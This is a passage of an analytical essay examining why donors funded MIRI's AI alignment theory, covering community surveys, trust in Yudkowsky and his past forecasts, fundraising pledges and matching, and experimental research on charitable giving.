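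This argument favours the 2014 donor in one respect. Karnofsky was a capable critic who had spent time on the subject, so he was more likely than a passing commenter to find any serious flaw. His failure to find one would therefore be stronger evidence that none existed.

But the donor had to judge whether the critic had failed. Someone who has absorbed an argument, along with its vocabulary and stock replies, will tend to find objections mistaken whether the argument is right or wrong. For example, such a reader might find a critique mistaken 95 percent of the time if the argument is right and 90 percent if it is wrong.

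| Reader, starting at 20 percent | Critique looks mistaken | Critique looks sound |
|---|---|---|
| Comes to the critique fresh | 33 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Has already absorbed the argument | 21 percent | 11 percent |

The second reader has learned almost nothing from a critique that looks mistaken, but may mistake themselves for the first reader. After three such critiques, they would then believe that their confidence should be 67 percent, when it should be about 23 percent. The donor tried to deal with this problem by reflecting for four months, but it is hard to correct for a bias by thinking more with the same ideas. A better test would be to ask several people who understood the subject, but had not learned it from Yudkowsky, whether the objections were foolish.

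MIRI's replies were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because Yudkowsky had taught the donor how to think about AI. The two were therefore likely to reject the same objections for the same reasons, even if both were wrong.

### What the surveys found

LessWrong surveyed its readers in 2014, and 1,503 people responded. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated MIRI's mission higher (3.9 on average) than its effectiveness (3.2). In a question about global catastrophes, 16 percent picked unfriendly AI and 21 percent picked an engineered pandemic.

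Of the 1,011 respondents who answered a question about donations to MIRI and the rationality training organisation it had spun off, at least three quarters had given nothing to either. A small minority gave a lot, which raised the average to $512 and the total to about $517,000. Many of the others may have had little to give. The median age was 26, the median income was $30,800, and more than a third were students.

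Respondents who approved of MIRI's mission were also somewhat more likely to believe in other unusual ideas that were popular on the forum. Approval had a correlation of 0.29 with belief in radical life extension, 0.26 with belief in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and 0.22 with belief that cryonics will work, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The survey's organisers suggested that a general tendency to agree with the Sequences explained this pattern. That fits the idea that MIRI's supporters had accepted a set of beliefs together rather than considering AI risk separately.

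The link between belief and donations is less clear. The organisers published a long list of correlations, some as weak as about 0.1, but it includes none between approval of MIRI's mission and the amount given. This doesn't rule out a connection, because correlation is a poor measure when most people give nothing and a few give thousands. But it does suggest that belief was far from enough to make someone a donor. Self-selection explains why the lack of results didn't put donors off, but it doesn't explain why one believer would give $5,000 and another nothing.

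The effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, overlapped with LessWrong. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues analysed answers from 813 people who identified with the movement. Thirty-one percent had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than through any other source. Asked which causes they supported, 332 people chose AI risk and 579 chose poverty. Seventy-seven had given to MIRI, the fourth-highest number for any charity, compared with 211 who had given to the Against Malaria Foundation.

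These figures probably exaggerate the importance of LessWrong and MIRI. The survey link was posted on LessWrong and sent to MIRI's mailing list, while GiveWell and several other large groups did not share it. Hurford and colleagues tried to check for bias by writing to 200 randomly chosen members of the movement's Facebook group and offering a chance to win $250, but only 28 took part, too few to show much. *Effective altruism survey results*, a separate analysis of the raw data, found the same median donation of $450 but warned that nobody could tell how well the sample represented the movement. A survey by the careers charity 80,000 Hours gives some support for LessWrong's large role, since it found that the forum was its users' second most common route into the movement.

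Among the effective altruists who reached the survey through LessWrong, 45.5 percent supported work on existential risk, compared with 40 percent of those who came through Facebook and 34 percent of the organisers' personal contacts. Hurford and colleagues marked this difference as highly significant in a table but said in the text that it was not significant. For these three groups alone, differences this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. LessWrong may have influenced people's priorities, but this survey can't establish that it did.

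Neither survey was designed to sample MIRI's donors, and neither provides much evidence about the few rich people who gave so much of the money. A proper test of self-selection would compare donors with people who had studied the argument just as carefully and declined to give.

### A community that produces its own evidence

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, studied how groups that share these beliefs form and keep going. They looked at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argued that the people involved make up one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

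A student might join a reading group, post on a forum, enter a prize competition and then get a job at an organisation whose staff took the same route. At each stage, the people who judge the newcomer's work are likely to accept the field's main premises. People who reject those premises tend to leave, so the remaining members agree more and more, even without any pressure to conform.

In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described how the team did its research. They began in 2022 by looking at who had received grants from the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived foundation backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They also conducted interviews, and Ahmed found most of the people she spoke to very earnest. Many had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or physics, and they had often read the same few books. They built quickly on one another's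 forum posts without peer review. Ahmed, who is sceptical of the field, said it was very hard to point to measurable signs that its work had made systems safer.

This account of how the filter works is plausible, but it is limited evidence about MIRI's donors. Ahmed and colleagues studied a much larger and richer field than the one that supported MIRI in 2010, and they looked at the whole community, not only individual donors. They also had no comparison group, even though most academic fields have their own textbooks, prizes and career paths, and few people become string theorists if they think string theory is hopeless. The researchers showed that the community shapes its members' beliefs, but they did not test whether those beliefs are less accurate than those of other communities.

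One difference may be how much outsiders check the work. The magazine Transformer suggested in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that researchers worried about existential risk had escaped some of academia's burdens by building their own intellectual world, but had perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is tiny and covers experimental work more than theory. A new paper can also rarely cite a replication of itself, so the finding is weaker evidence of a lack of outside checking than it looks.

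Someone studying the field's opinions can end up interviewing only people who already share its basic beliefs. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field to give their own views without deferring to others. This was a sensible precaution against copied opinions, but everyone interviewed already accepted, at least in part, that AI could threaten human survival, so their agreement on that point can't count as evidence for it.

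### Being selected and being right

This self-selection doesn't make the donors wrong. People who fund earthquake research also tend to believe, correctly, that earthquakes are dangerous. The worry about AI also predates LessWrong. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, forty years before MIRI existed, that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

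The worry has also spread widely since the 2014 donor wrote. Ahmed and colleagues noted that news media regularly discussed AI as a threat to human existence and that policymakers in America and Europe had turned to the AI safety community for answers. Some of this spread is weak confirmation, because it came from the same people reaching a bigger audience with more money. The FTX Future Fund had paid for research and media that carried the community's ideas to outsiders. Ahmed also said on Overthink that many people who had been sceptical became very worried after using ChatGPT. Their change of mind is stronger evidence, because it came from using a working system after the essays had failed to persuade them.

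So the donors deserve credit for taking the danger seriously when few others did. But MIRI's case also depended on the problem being neglected and on its kind of theory being useful. Ahmed thinks the field is no longer neglected, so a donor who gave for that reason in 2014 should have reconsidered since. The spread of concern is also very weak evidence that the theory is useful. The systems that alarmed people came from training large neural networks on huge amounts of text, and a person can be frightened by them without thinking that logical induction will help.

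It is harder to judge whether the donors' way of reaching conclusions has worked. The 2014 donor trusted a small group over most of the experts who disagreed with it, and many experts later moved towards the group's view on the danger of AI. But the LessWrong survey suggests that people who reasoned this way often took up several unpopular ideas at once, and nobody yet knows whether cryonics works or whether the many-worlds interpretation is true. The shift in expert opinion on AI is encouraging, but a fair assessment would also have to consider these people's other ideas, and those of other small groups that were just as sure the experts had misunderstood them.

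## Trust in Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues

For most donors, relying on someone else's judgement of MIRI's theorems meant relying on the people who had written them.

People rely on experts in this way whenever they buy what economists call a credence good, something whose quality they can't judge even after using it. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair can't tell whether a cheaper one would have worked. The mechanic can tell, but he earns more if he finds a serious fault. Drivers protect themselves by getting a second opinion or going to a mechanic who has treated their friends honestly.

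Donors to alignment theory had little way to tell whether the work they funded had succeeded. MIRI had also identified the problem it was offering to solve, and in its early years there was hardly anyone else to ask. Trusting its researchers could still be reasonable, because a programmer with a few spare evenings wasn't going to become a better judge of decision theory than people who worked on it full time.

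The researchers don't seem to have been motivated by money. In a 2011 interview, MIRI staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000 and Salamon $36,000. Donors had fair grounds for thinking them sincere, but sincere researchers can still be wrong, so donors also had to trust their judgement.

In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that his work on AI, decision theory and rationality ought to show that he had a sufficient chance of picking good mathematical problems. He said that anyone this work hadn't convinced should probably fund MIRI's rationality-training spin-off instead. He added that he had never claimed to be good at managing people.

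### A donor who vouched for MIRI

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about rationality and AI, gave MIRI $10,000 in December 2017 and published his reasons. He called MIRI by far the best place to give that he knew of. He began with the usual argument that AI was dangerous, which he said did not depend on private information.

His case for MIRI in particular was more personal. He knew Yudkowsky, Soares and others there and thought them brilliant, and his experience with them led him to trust that they would do what they believed was best for the future. He had read many of their recent papers and found them excellent. He also credited MIRI with seeing from the start how hard the problem was, when most people who talked about AI safety suggested strategies with essentially no chance of working.

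He was impressed by logical induction but valued MIRI's work on functional decision theory more. Under causal decision theory, the standard rival, an agent should pick the act with the best effects. An agent following functional decision theory should instead choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is used.

Suppose 100 players each play one game against a random opponent, without knowing who it is. Two players who cooperate get $3 each, and two who defect get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. A causal reasoner defects, because that pays more whatever the opponent does. But if 99 of the players use functional decision theory, each knows that nearly all the others will decide as it does, so they cooperate. They earn about $2.97 each on average, instead of the $1 each would get if everyone defected.

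A reader of Mowshowitz's statement objected with a case like this, because the hundredth player, a causal reasoner, defects and takes $5. Mowshowitz replied that the others had still chosen correctly, and that someone else doing better didn't mean they had lost. The reader thought it was an open problem whether people should use such theories in real life.

Mowshowitz had no such doubts, and said the theory had greatly improved his own decisions. This gave him a benefit from MIRI's work that he could check for himself, which few of its donors had. But his experience was evidence only that the theory could help a person think, not that it would make an AI safer.

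He also had information that he couldn't share, partly because it was confidential, and said only that on balance it favoured MIRI. He gave without conditions or matching funds so that the gift would be a costly signal of how hard he had thought, and he believed that for a donor of his size the signal mattered more than the money. He then listed reasons to discount this signal. Most of his friends came from the community around Yudkowsky's essays, he had met his wife at one of its meetups, several MIRI staff were friends of his, and he had once run a strategy meeting for them. He told readers to do their own analysis and to give elsewhere if they reached a different conclusion.

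Mowshowitz's recommendation was unusually candid, but strangers could learn only so much from it because they couldn't weigh information they hadn't seen. His $10,000 gift is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he was right. Readers were also less likely to hear from someone who knew MIRI just as well but was unimpressed, since that person would have had no gift to announce and might have risked friendships by speaking up.

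Donors may find it no easier to choose whom to believe than whom to fund. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant proposed a "generalized MIRI donor strategy", in which donors would find well-motivated people who had already produced work the donors could evaluate, and give them enough money to stop worrying about appearances. A second participant asked what share of alignment donors could evaluate any of the work, and how a non-expert could find a trustworthy adviser. The first suggested looking for people who were curious and whose predictions came true, but admitted that others learn to imitate the signs of good thinking. Donors who couldn't judge might do better to let a more technical friend decide, or not to give to AI at all.

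### What the Sequences proved

Yudkowsky never attended college (Scientific American, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*), so donors had no degree to judge him by. But many had read the Sequences, his hundreds of pages on good reasoning. It was natural for those who found them clear and persuasive to assume that he also reasoned well about AI.

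Holden Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to trust Yudkowsky because of the Sequences, his essays on rationality. By 2012 Karnofsky had read most of them, enjoyed them and found little to disagree with. But he compared them to enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player, which would not show that the writer could play. He suspected that fans credited Yudkowsky with superior rationality because the essays seemed clever, without checking how much in them was new or useful. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders would recognise, such as a successful business, a prestigious award or a clear innovation.

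He had asked for the same thing in the 2011 interview, and suggested that people with special insight into AI should be able to produce better speech recognition or translation software. MIRI's staff said they were trying to publish in academic journals, but worried that releasing general advances in AI would bring the danger closer. This worry followed from their beliefs, so a donor had to accept those beliefs before accepting MIRI's reason for not taking one of the few available tests of its competence.

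In his reply to the 2012 critique, Muehlhauser argued that rationality, as cognitive scientists use the word, predicts worldly success less well than Karnofsky supposed. He also cited a group of LessWrong members who had taken a battery of reasoning tests without training for it and had done better than any other group that he knew of. He concluded only that they seemed more rational than the general population. He conceded that MIRI's staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had at times run the organisation pretty irrationally.

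Muehlhauser was right that success is a crude measure of rationality, since it also depends on luck and on what a person wants. But his tests were little help to a donor. They measured readers of the Sequences, not the author. A commenter pointed out that they also mostly detect slips that are rarely anyone's worst mistakes, such as letting a number on a spinning wheel influence a guess about how many African countries are in the United Nations. Someone who avoided every such slip could still pick the wrong branch of mathematics.

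Part of the Sequences allows a better test because its subject has established experts. Yudkowsky argued for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens, and treated the matter as settled. Scott Aaronson, a leading researcher in quantum computing, thought Yudkowsky had got most of the technical material right but was too sure of the conclusion. Paul Christiano also thought many-worlds was likely, but objected to Yudkowsky comparing it with the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun. A former professional physicist was more impressed, saying that Yudkowsky kept reaching the same conclusions he had, even where the physics literature was a mess.

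*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* complains more broadly that the Sequences praise experiment but reach definite conclusions about quantum physics and AI from thought experiments alone. In physics, other people's experiments limit how far a clever amateur can go wrong, but in 2008 nobody could run equivalent experiments on superhuman AI. The physics essays were therefore a good reason to take Yudkowsky's ideas about AI seriously, but not to share his confidence in them.

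### Jaan Tallinn looks for a rebuttal

A donor who didn't want to judge Yudkowsky from his essays could look at who else supported him. In the 2011 interview, MIRI's staff said their two biggest endorsements were probably from Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Thiel had provided $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that they estimated MIRI had raised over the previous year.

Thiel had praised MIRI as a philanthropic bet, but Karnofsky could find no public statement from him agreeing with its specific views. Karnofsky had heard Thiel speak at the Singularity Summits and thought he probably disagreed with them, since he seemed to want innovation of all kinds to go faster. Thiel may have been giving to support the conferences, or ambitious technology in general. Anyone who gave to Friendly AI research because Thiel did could have been funding work he didn't mean to support. Muehlhauser accepted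 that MIRI lacked impressive endorsements and said it hadn't tried very hard to get them, though he pointed out that the leading AI textbook now discussed Yudkowsky's work.

The staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to MIRI's ideas. Tallinn found no one, and became a donor and open supporter.

The story of Tallinn's search is second-hand and comes from people who had an interest in telling it. If it is accurate, Tallinn did more than most donors by looking for people who might prove him wrong. But he searched for only a few days in one region. Karnofsky, who had also seen few decisive answers to MIRI's arguments, suggested that the people best placed to answer them were more or less ignoring them. A search like Tallinn's could therefore find no rebuttal either because the arguments were unanswerable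 or because nobody competent had tried to answer them.

Karnofsky said that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. When they spoke later that year, he told Tallinn that some of MIRI's work seemed a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. In 2012 he was still referring readers to the transcript for a fuller account of his objections.

Karnofsky's main doubts in 2011 were about MIRI's team and approach, not the danger itself, so even a perfect search would not have resolved them.

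### Yudkowsky's forecasts

Yudkowsky had also warned about AI long before most experts took the idea seriously, which is probably the best reason anyone had to trust him. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, acknowledged this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) and thought the risk deserved extremely serious attention. But Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that people were adopting this estimate because Yudkowsky had made it. He argued that they should give it no more weight than the estimate of any other clever person who had spent a long time on the subject.

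His evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Flare, the programming language that MIRI later abandoned, was part of this effort. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language could realistically solve.

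In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and then building an AI that could reprogram itself and soon transform the world. Hanson thought that computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more. Garfinkel judged that progress since then had looked more like Hanson's picture. He also believed that Yudkowsky had overrated several of his own arguments for AI risk and had never publicly taken account of his mixed record.

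The 2001 prediction is the most relevant to donors because it was about the value of MIRI's own research. Yudkowsky was predicting what his own team would do, and the team built nothing of the kind, although the latest date he gave looks less implausible in 2026 than it did in 2022.

The replies were long and often critical. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's high-school essays. At that age, Habryka had believed that any given nuclear power station was quite likely to explode in a given year. Yudkowsky had repeatedly disowned his writing from that period and labelled the 2001 date a guess. Habryka thought Yudkowsky was right on the later examples, and said it made no sense to criticise someone for not admitting errors he didn't think he had made. Garfinkel answered that very few people that age start an organisation and devote years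 of work to such a belief.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, said that a mixed record comes with doing original work, and that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. He thought deferring to someone was useful mainly for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done extremely well by that standard. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original but said this didn't make his probability estimates reliable.

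Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, added that the probabilities matter greatly to anyone who has to allocate money now. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, then preventing a deadly pandemic only helps humanity's long-term survival in the remaining 1 case in 10,000. If the figure is below 50 percent, the same work keeps more than half its value. A donor choosing between charities faces this kind of decision, so knowing which ideas are interesting isn't enough.

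Garfinkel later wrote that he had not really argued for his main claim about how much people should defer, and that he should have defended it properly or dropped it. He also explained that, some years before, he had read through old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, overconfident prediction had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. He picked the first examples that came to mind, then realised he couldn't show that they were representative. So he dropped the claim about every stage and told readers that the examples were cherry-picked. He still thought the record showed a bias towards drama and overconfidence.

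A list made this way can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong, but it does show that he had once been very confident about a research programme of his own that came to little. A donor could have known this by 2010. The same donor would have had few better guides to whether AI was worth worrying about at all. One of Garfinkel's critics thought Yudkowsky was about the best person in the world to listen to on the subject between 2004 and 2014, and called him overconfident in the same comment. Garfinkel suggested that being early and being overconfident might go together, because one way to reach a conclusion early is to need less evidence for it than other people do.

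### When MIRI changed its mind

Some donors trusted the argument for agent foundations, others trusted MIRI as a group, and others trusted Yudkowsky himself. All of them would have given to MIRI for years, so we can't tell them apart by their gifts alone. But they should respond differently to changes at MIRI. A donor convinced by the argument should stop giving if MIRI abandons agent foundations, one who trusts the group should keep giving as long as the same sort of people are in charge, and one who trusts Yudkowsky should follow him if he leaves.

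A supporter gave Yudkowsky cryptocurrency directly rather than through MIRI. Commenters put its value at about $1 million. Yudkowsky understood that the gift was partly meant to give him savings so that he would feel freer to say what he thought or change his mind. It also gave him an answer to critics who said that he and Soares would lose their jobs if they announced that the risk from AI was low.

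Yudkowsky replied that he had already sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he realised that alignment might be necessary and told MIRI's main funder, who had been paying for a rush to build powerful AI. In the early 2020s he declared that technical alignment work would not be finished in time, and MIRI mostly switched to warning the world. He thought this suggested that a third change would not put him out of work either.

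If the main supporter in 2001 kept giving after the purpose of the gifts had nearly reversed, that is strong evidence of trust in Yudkowsky. But it is evidence about only one donor, or one couple if he meant the Atkinses. The later change, from theory to public warnings, involved many more people and is harder to interpret. Someone who believed AI was dangerous could support theory in 2015 and public warnings in 2024 without any special faith in Yudkowsky, just as a person worried about cancer might fund a laboratory one year and an anti-smoking campaign another. How much people gave after each change also matters, and MIRI's survival doesn't show that the same people were giving.

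Both times Yudkowsky changed his view, he told supporters that the situation was worse than he had thought. They had never had to decide whether to keep paying him after hearing that it was better, so neither change tested what the critics had said.

Some donors regarded MIRI's willingness to change as a reason for trust. One supporter who commented on Mowshowitz's statement had watched MIRI's strategy shift over the years as AI changed, found this reassuring, and trusted its staff to keep adjusting. This is sensible up to a point, since researchers who never change course are probably not paying attention. But if a donor is reassured both when MIRI keeps to its plan and when it drops the plan, neither outcome can lower that donor's trust.

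The donors who trusted Yudkowsky to say which research was worth doing had funded theory largely on his word. By the early 2020s, they were also relying on his word that the theory would not be ready in time.

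## Community identity

Some LessWrong readers believed that AI was dangerous and trusted Yudkowsky about it, but didn't donate. Perhaps the donors were the ones who felt most strongly that they belonged to the community.

MIRI had largely built the community its donors belonged to. In *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012), it said it had spent years building a movement to gain supporters and find possible researchers. Its salaried staff had written much of LessWrong's core material. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he had tried other things for years before LessWrong started to work, and that he knew of no good way to increase MIRI's funding without rationalists, as the forum's regulars call themselves.

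If this explanation is right, regulars gave to MIRI to show that they were part of the group, and gave more because they saw one another give. They would have shown their membership as soon as they gave, whether or not anyone ever found a use for the theorems, so a lack of checkable results would have mattered very little to them.

### Asking donors to speak up

Yudkowsky thought his readers were bad at supporting causes as a group. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (2009), he recalled the annual appeal at his childhood synagogue, where the rabbi and treasurer explained the expenses and members called out pledges from their seats. He then described an online appeal he had run for a young nonprofit, evidently MIRI. People on the mailing lists quickly posted their reasons for not donating, or suggested other sources of money without offering to approach them. Others donated privately, including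 one who sent $111.11 with a note that ended "this one is trying to be for all". None of these donors told the mailing lists, so the next day they saw only arguments against donating.

He blamed a culture in which people show their intelligence by objecting. Conference audiences don't mind when questioners dispute a graph, but they would be alarmed if one person after another came to the microphone just to call the speaker brilliant. He also thought his readers were ashamed of strong feelings. He wanted people to voice both support and criticism, because someone who hears only the criticism will underestimate how many others agree. He didn't want them to copy cults, where members hide their doubts and the doubters eventually leave.

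He was right about that, but he also thought the synagogue had roughly the right approach, which was for members to raise their objections at some other time. That works well enough when members can see what their money buys, but less well for a charity whose donors can't judge its research, since they most need to hear objections just before they give.

In a sequel, *Your Price for Joining*, Yudkowsky argued that the same people demanded too much before joining a shared project. He compared them to 50 people dividing a sum of money, each insisting on at least 20 percent. But he acknowledged that a group people join too easily has little reason to correct its mistakes. Donors who took his advice would be easier to organise, but might be slower to insist on results.

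### Pledges, karma and matching

By the winter of 2010–11, many LessWrong readers were posting about their donations. In MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match every gift until 20 January, up to $125,000. One reader announced a gift of $2,700, the entire balance of their bank account. When someone asked whether this was wise, the donor mentioned a secure job, substantial savings elsewhere and relatives who would help in an emergency. Another reader recognised about half a dozen techniques of influence in the announcement and could feel some of them working. A third cheerfully said they had given a little extra because of the social pressure. When a sceptic complained about the thread, someone replied that Yudkowsky's essay was almost certainly the main reason so many people were posting that they had donated.

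Early in the campaign, a donor added up the gifts announced in the thread and got about $6,700, while MIRI's progress bar showed $8,500. If both figures were current, nearly four fifths of the money had come from people who announced their gifts publicly. The keenest forum users probably gave first, so the share may have fallen later. MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) reported that donors had met the target and that the organisation was preparing a page where they could explain why they gave.

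Members also organised their own appeals. One who gave $500 a month urged others to post their donations, saying the peer pressure would do good. In January 2012, Chris Hallquist's *Tell LessWrong about your charitable donations* quoted Yudkowsky's essay at length and asked to hear from MIRI's donors in particular. One donor had given MIRI $1,800 over the past year, mainly because they liked the staff and wanted to "signal to them that I am part of their community". The donor realised that this wouldn't persuade a stranger and said the importance of the work was a better reason for others to give.

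Another donor in the thread had given MIRI $4,531, about a tenth of their take-home pay for 2011. They cited a massive payoff, impending doom and trust in the management, the reasons "you always hear". They had a separate budget for "fuzzies", the forum's word for warm feelings, and from it had given about another 1 percent to Wikipedia, digital-rights campaigners and friends running marathons.

The winter 2012 fundraiser felt somewhat like a game. A donor who had mailed a cheque for $3,000 wrote "Now give me my karma", meaning the points readers award to comments. At one point, a comment reporting a $20,000 gift had 27 points, one reporting $250 had 13, and one reporting $20, with a joke, had 9. When someone asked whether putting their name on the public donor list would help MIRI, the reply was "Social proof. Very useful." Another donor wanted to overtake Tallinn on the Top Donors page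 to show that a middle-class person could do better than the rich, but kept slipping down the rankings.

Eight donors provided $115,000 in matching funds that winter, and MIRI thanked them by name. One of them, Evans, had also been among the five sponsors MIRI named for an earlier $100,000 match. Another, Mihaly Barasz, had spent a week that year working on a Friendly AI problem with Yudkowsky and two others, so he had little need to rely on the forum to learn what MIRI's research was like.

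Matching donations can be a sensible way to cooperate as well as a social device. Suppose two people would each rather keep a dollar than have MIRI receive one, but would each give up a dollar if MIRI received two. Neither will give alone, but if each promises to give only when the other does, both will give and prefer the result to keeping their money.

A promise to match donations has to be genuine, though. Jeff Kaufman, who was raising money for a malaria charity, admitted in *Donation Matching* (2013) that his match was a "donor illusion", because he would give the charity any unclaimed money at the end of the year anyway. A LessWrong member tried to make sure a $1,000 match produced new money by offering it only to people who would not otherwise have given. According to a comment on *Last chance to donate for 2011* (2011), $800 of it was going to MIRI.

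### Experiments on other donors

Economists have studied these motives at other charities. In 1989 and 1990, James Andreoni described donors who care about what their money achieves and also enjoy the act of giving. That enjoyment is now known as warm glow. *A Field Experiment in Charitable Contribution* (Shang and Croson, 2009) contrasts his model with pure altruism. In the simplest version of pure altruism, a donor cares only about a charity's total income, and so gives $1,000 less when someone else gives $1,000 more. A donor who feels a warm glow cuts back by less, because another person's gift doesn't provide that feeling.

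Studies of real donations generally don't find that donors cut their giving dollar for dollar when others give more. Warm glow could therefore have kept small donors giving to MIRI after Thiel and Tallinn arrived, even without evidence that the research was useful. But a donor who believed MIRI could always use more money would also have kept giving, so continued giving alone is weak evidence of warm glow.

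Shang and Croson tested whether people give more when they hear what someone else gave. In June and September 2003, experimenters answered the telephones during fund drives at an American public radio station. They told some callers, truthfully, that another member had given $75, $180 or $300, and told others nothing. They then asked how much the caller wanted to pledge. Among the 538 callers with complete records, those who heard about the $300 gift pledged $119.70 on average, compared with $106.72 for those who heard nothing. The $180 figure made a clear difference only in some analyses, and the $75 figure made no clear difference.

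The $300 figure reliably affected only new members, who probably had less idea of what to give. A year later, 32 percent of the new members who had heard it gave again, compared with 12 percent of those who had heard nothing. *The Impact of Social Information on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Murphy, Batmunkh and colleagues, 2015) tried to repeat the experiment and found no effect, but most of the donors it studied were renewing members.

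Other work suggests that renewing members do respond to another donor's gift when the amount is chosen relative to their own past giving. In *The impact of downward social information on contribution decisions*, Croson and Shang told members about a gift larger or smaller than their own from the year before, and the members' new donations moved towards that amount in both cases. A LessWrong thread full of $20 gifts might therefore have lowered some donations.

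Much like a new caller to the radio station, a newcomer to LessWrong had little idea of what a normal gift was but could see a list of other people's gifts. But the callers had already decided to give, so the experiment shows how social information changes the size of a gift, not whether it affects the decision to give. The callers had also heard the station's programmes, so other donors influenced them even though they could judge what they were paying for.

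Matching affects whether people give. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) wrote to 50,083 past donors to a liberal American civil-liberties group. Two thirds of the letters announced that a fellow member would match donations, and the rest did not mention a match. The offer raised the number of people who gave by 22 percent and the money raised per letter by 19 percent.

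The experimenters also varied the match, offering $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar. The larger matches raised no more than the $1 match, so donors don't seem to have been looking for the most matching money per dollar. The offer may have worked as a sign that someone else cared, or as a reason to give now. Nearly all of the gain came from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where the match raised revenue by 55 percent. Supporters of a liberal group are outnumbered in those states, so they may have valued knowing that another member was giving more than supporters elsewhere did. Karlan and List didn't test that explanation, but LessWrong readers with unusual worries about AI could have felt the same way.

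These experiments make it likely that MIRI's public pledges and matches raised some extra money. They don't explain why the money went to alignment theory, because the same methods also raise money for radio programmes and lawsuits.

### Wanting to be seen, and wanting to be generous

Anonymous gifts count against the idea that donors mainly wanted other members to see them give. The person who sent $111.11 told nobody on the mailing lists, and whoever made the large cryptocurrency gift of 2021 got no public credit for it. These donors may still have wanted to be the kind of person who helps. The note sent with the $111.11, which only its recipients would see, reads like a statement of that wish.

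A donor can also be anonymous to some people and known to others. One who gave $130,000 in 2012 posted under a pseudonym, but other readers recognized it from the forum and congratulated the donor. The $1,800 donor mainly wanted MIRI's staff to notice, which doesn't require a public list.

A donor to Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong and an events venue, Lighthaven, has described these motives in unusual detail. The donor nearly gave $10 to avoid having to think about it, but decided to make an effort. They first dealt with a reflex against parting with large sums. When they thought in general terms about a world with the forum and venue in it, about $25 seemed right. They then considered what they had personally gained, which they thought could justify anything from $100 to $10,000, but lowered this to the hundreds because they worried about emergencies and a future family.

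The donor then imagined hearing that Lighthaven had closed for lack of money, and judged from the regret they expected to feel that they should give $300 to $500. They noticed themselves hoping that others would give enough, disliked the thought, and asked what sort of person they wanted to be when people needed them. They settled on around $500, and the chance that announcing a large gift would encourage others hardly changed the amount. The donor next considered AI alignment, which they pictured as a "black hole" that could swallow all their savings and probably give nothing useful back. Giving another few hundred dollars still felt better than not giving it. Finally, they thought about the staff they knew and wanted to support, reached $800 or $900, and rounded up to $1,000.

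By this account, the donor cared more about who they wanted to be than about how the gift would look. They also added money for alignment while expecting it to achieve nothing, which is hard to explain by expected value alone. But Lightcone runs a website and a venue that the donor values, so gratitude could play a larger part than it would in a gift to MIRI for theorems. The account prompted at least one reader to remember that LessWrong mattered to them too and to give $10.

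### The community as a source of information

Donors could reply that a community is a good place to learn which charities deserve money. The economist Lise Vesterlund has modelled donors who treat other people's gifts as evidence of a charity's quality, which can be reasonable. During the 2010–11 challenge, a sceptic doubted that LessWrong readers had happened to find the world's best charity. One answer was that people go where others reason carefully because good ideas are easier to find there, so MIRI's prominence on the forum counted in its favour. Another reader objected that intelligent people also campaign against evolution.

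Pledges, like critiques, are separate evidence only if people reached their conclusions independently. If nineteen of twenty donors followed the first, the twenty pledges together are barely stronger evidence than one. A newcomer reading the thread had little way to tell whether donors had followed each other.

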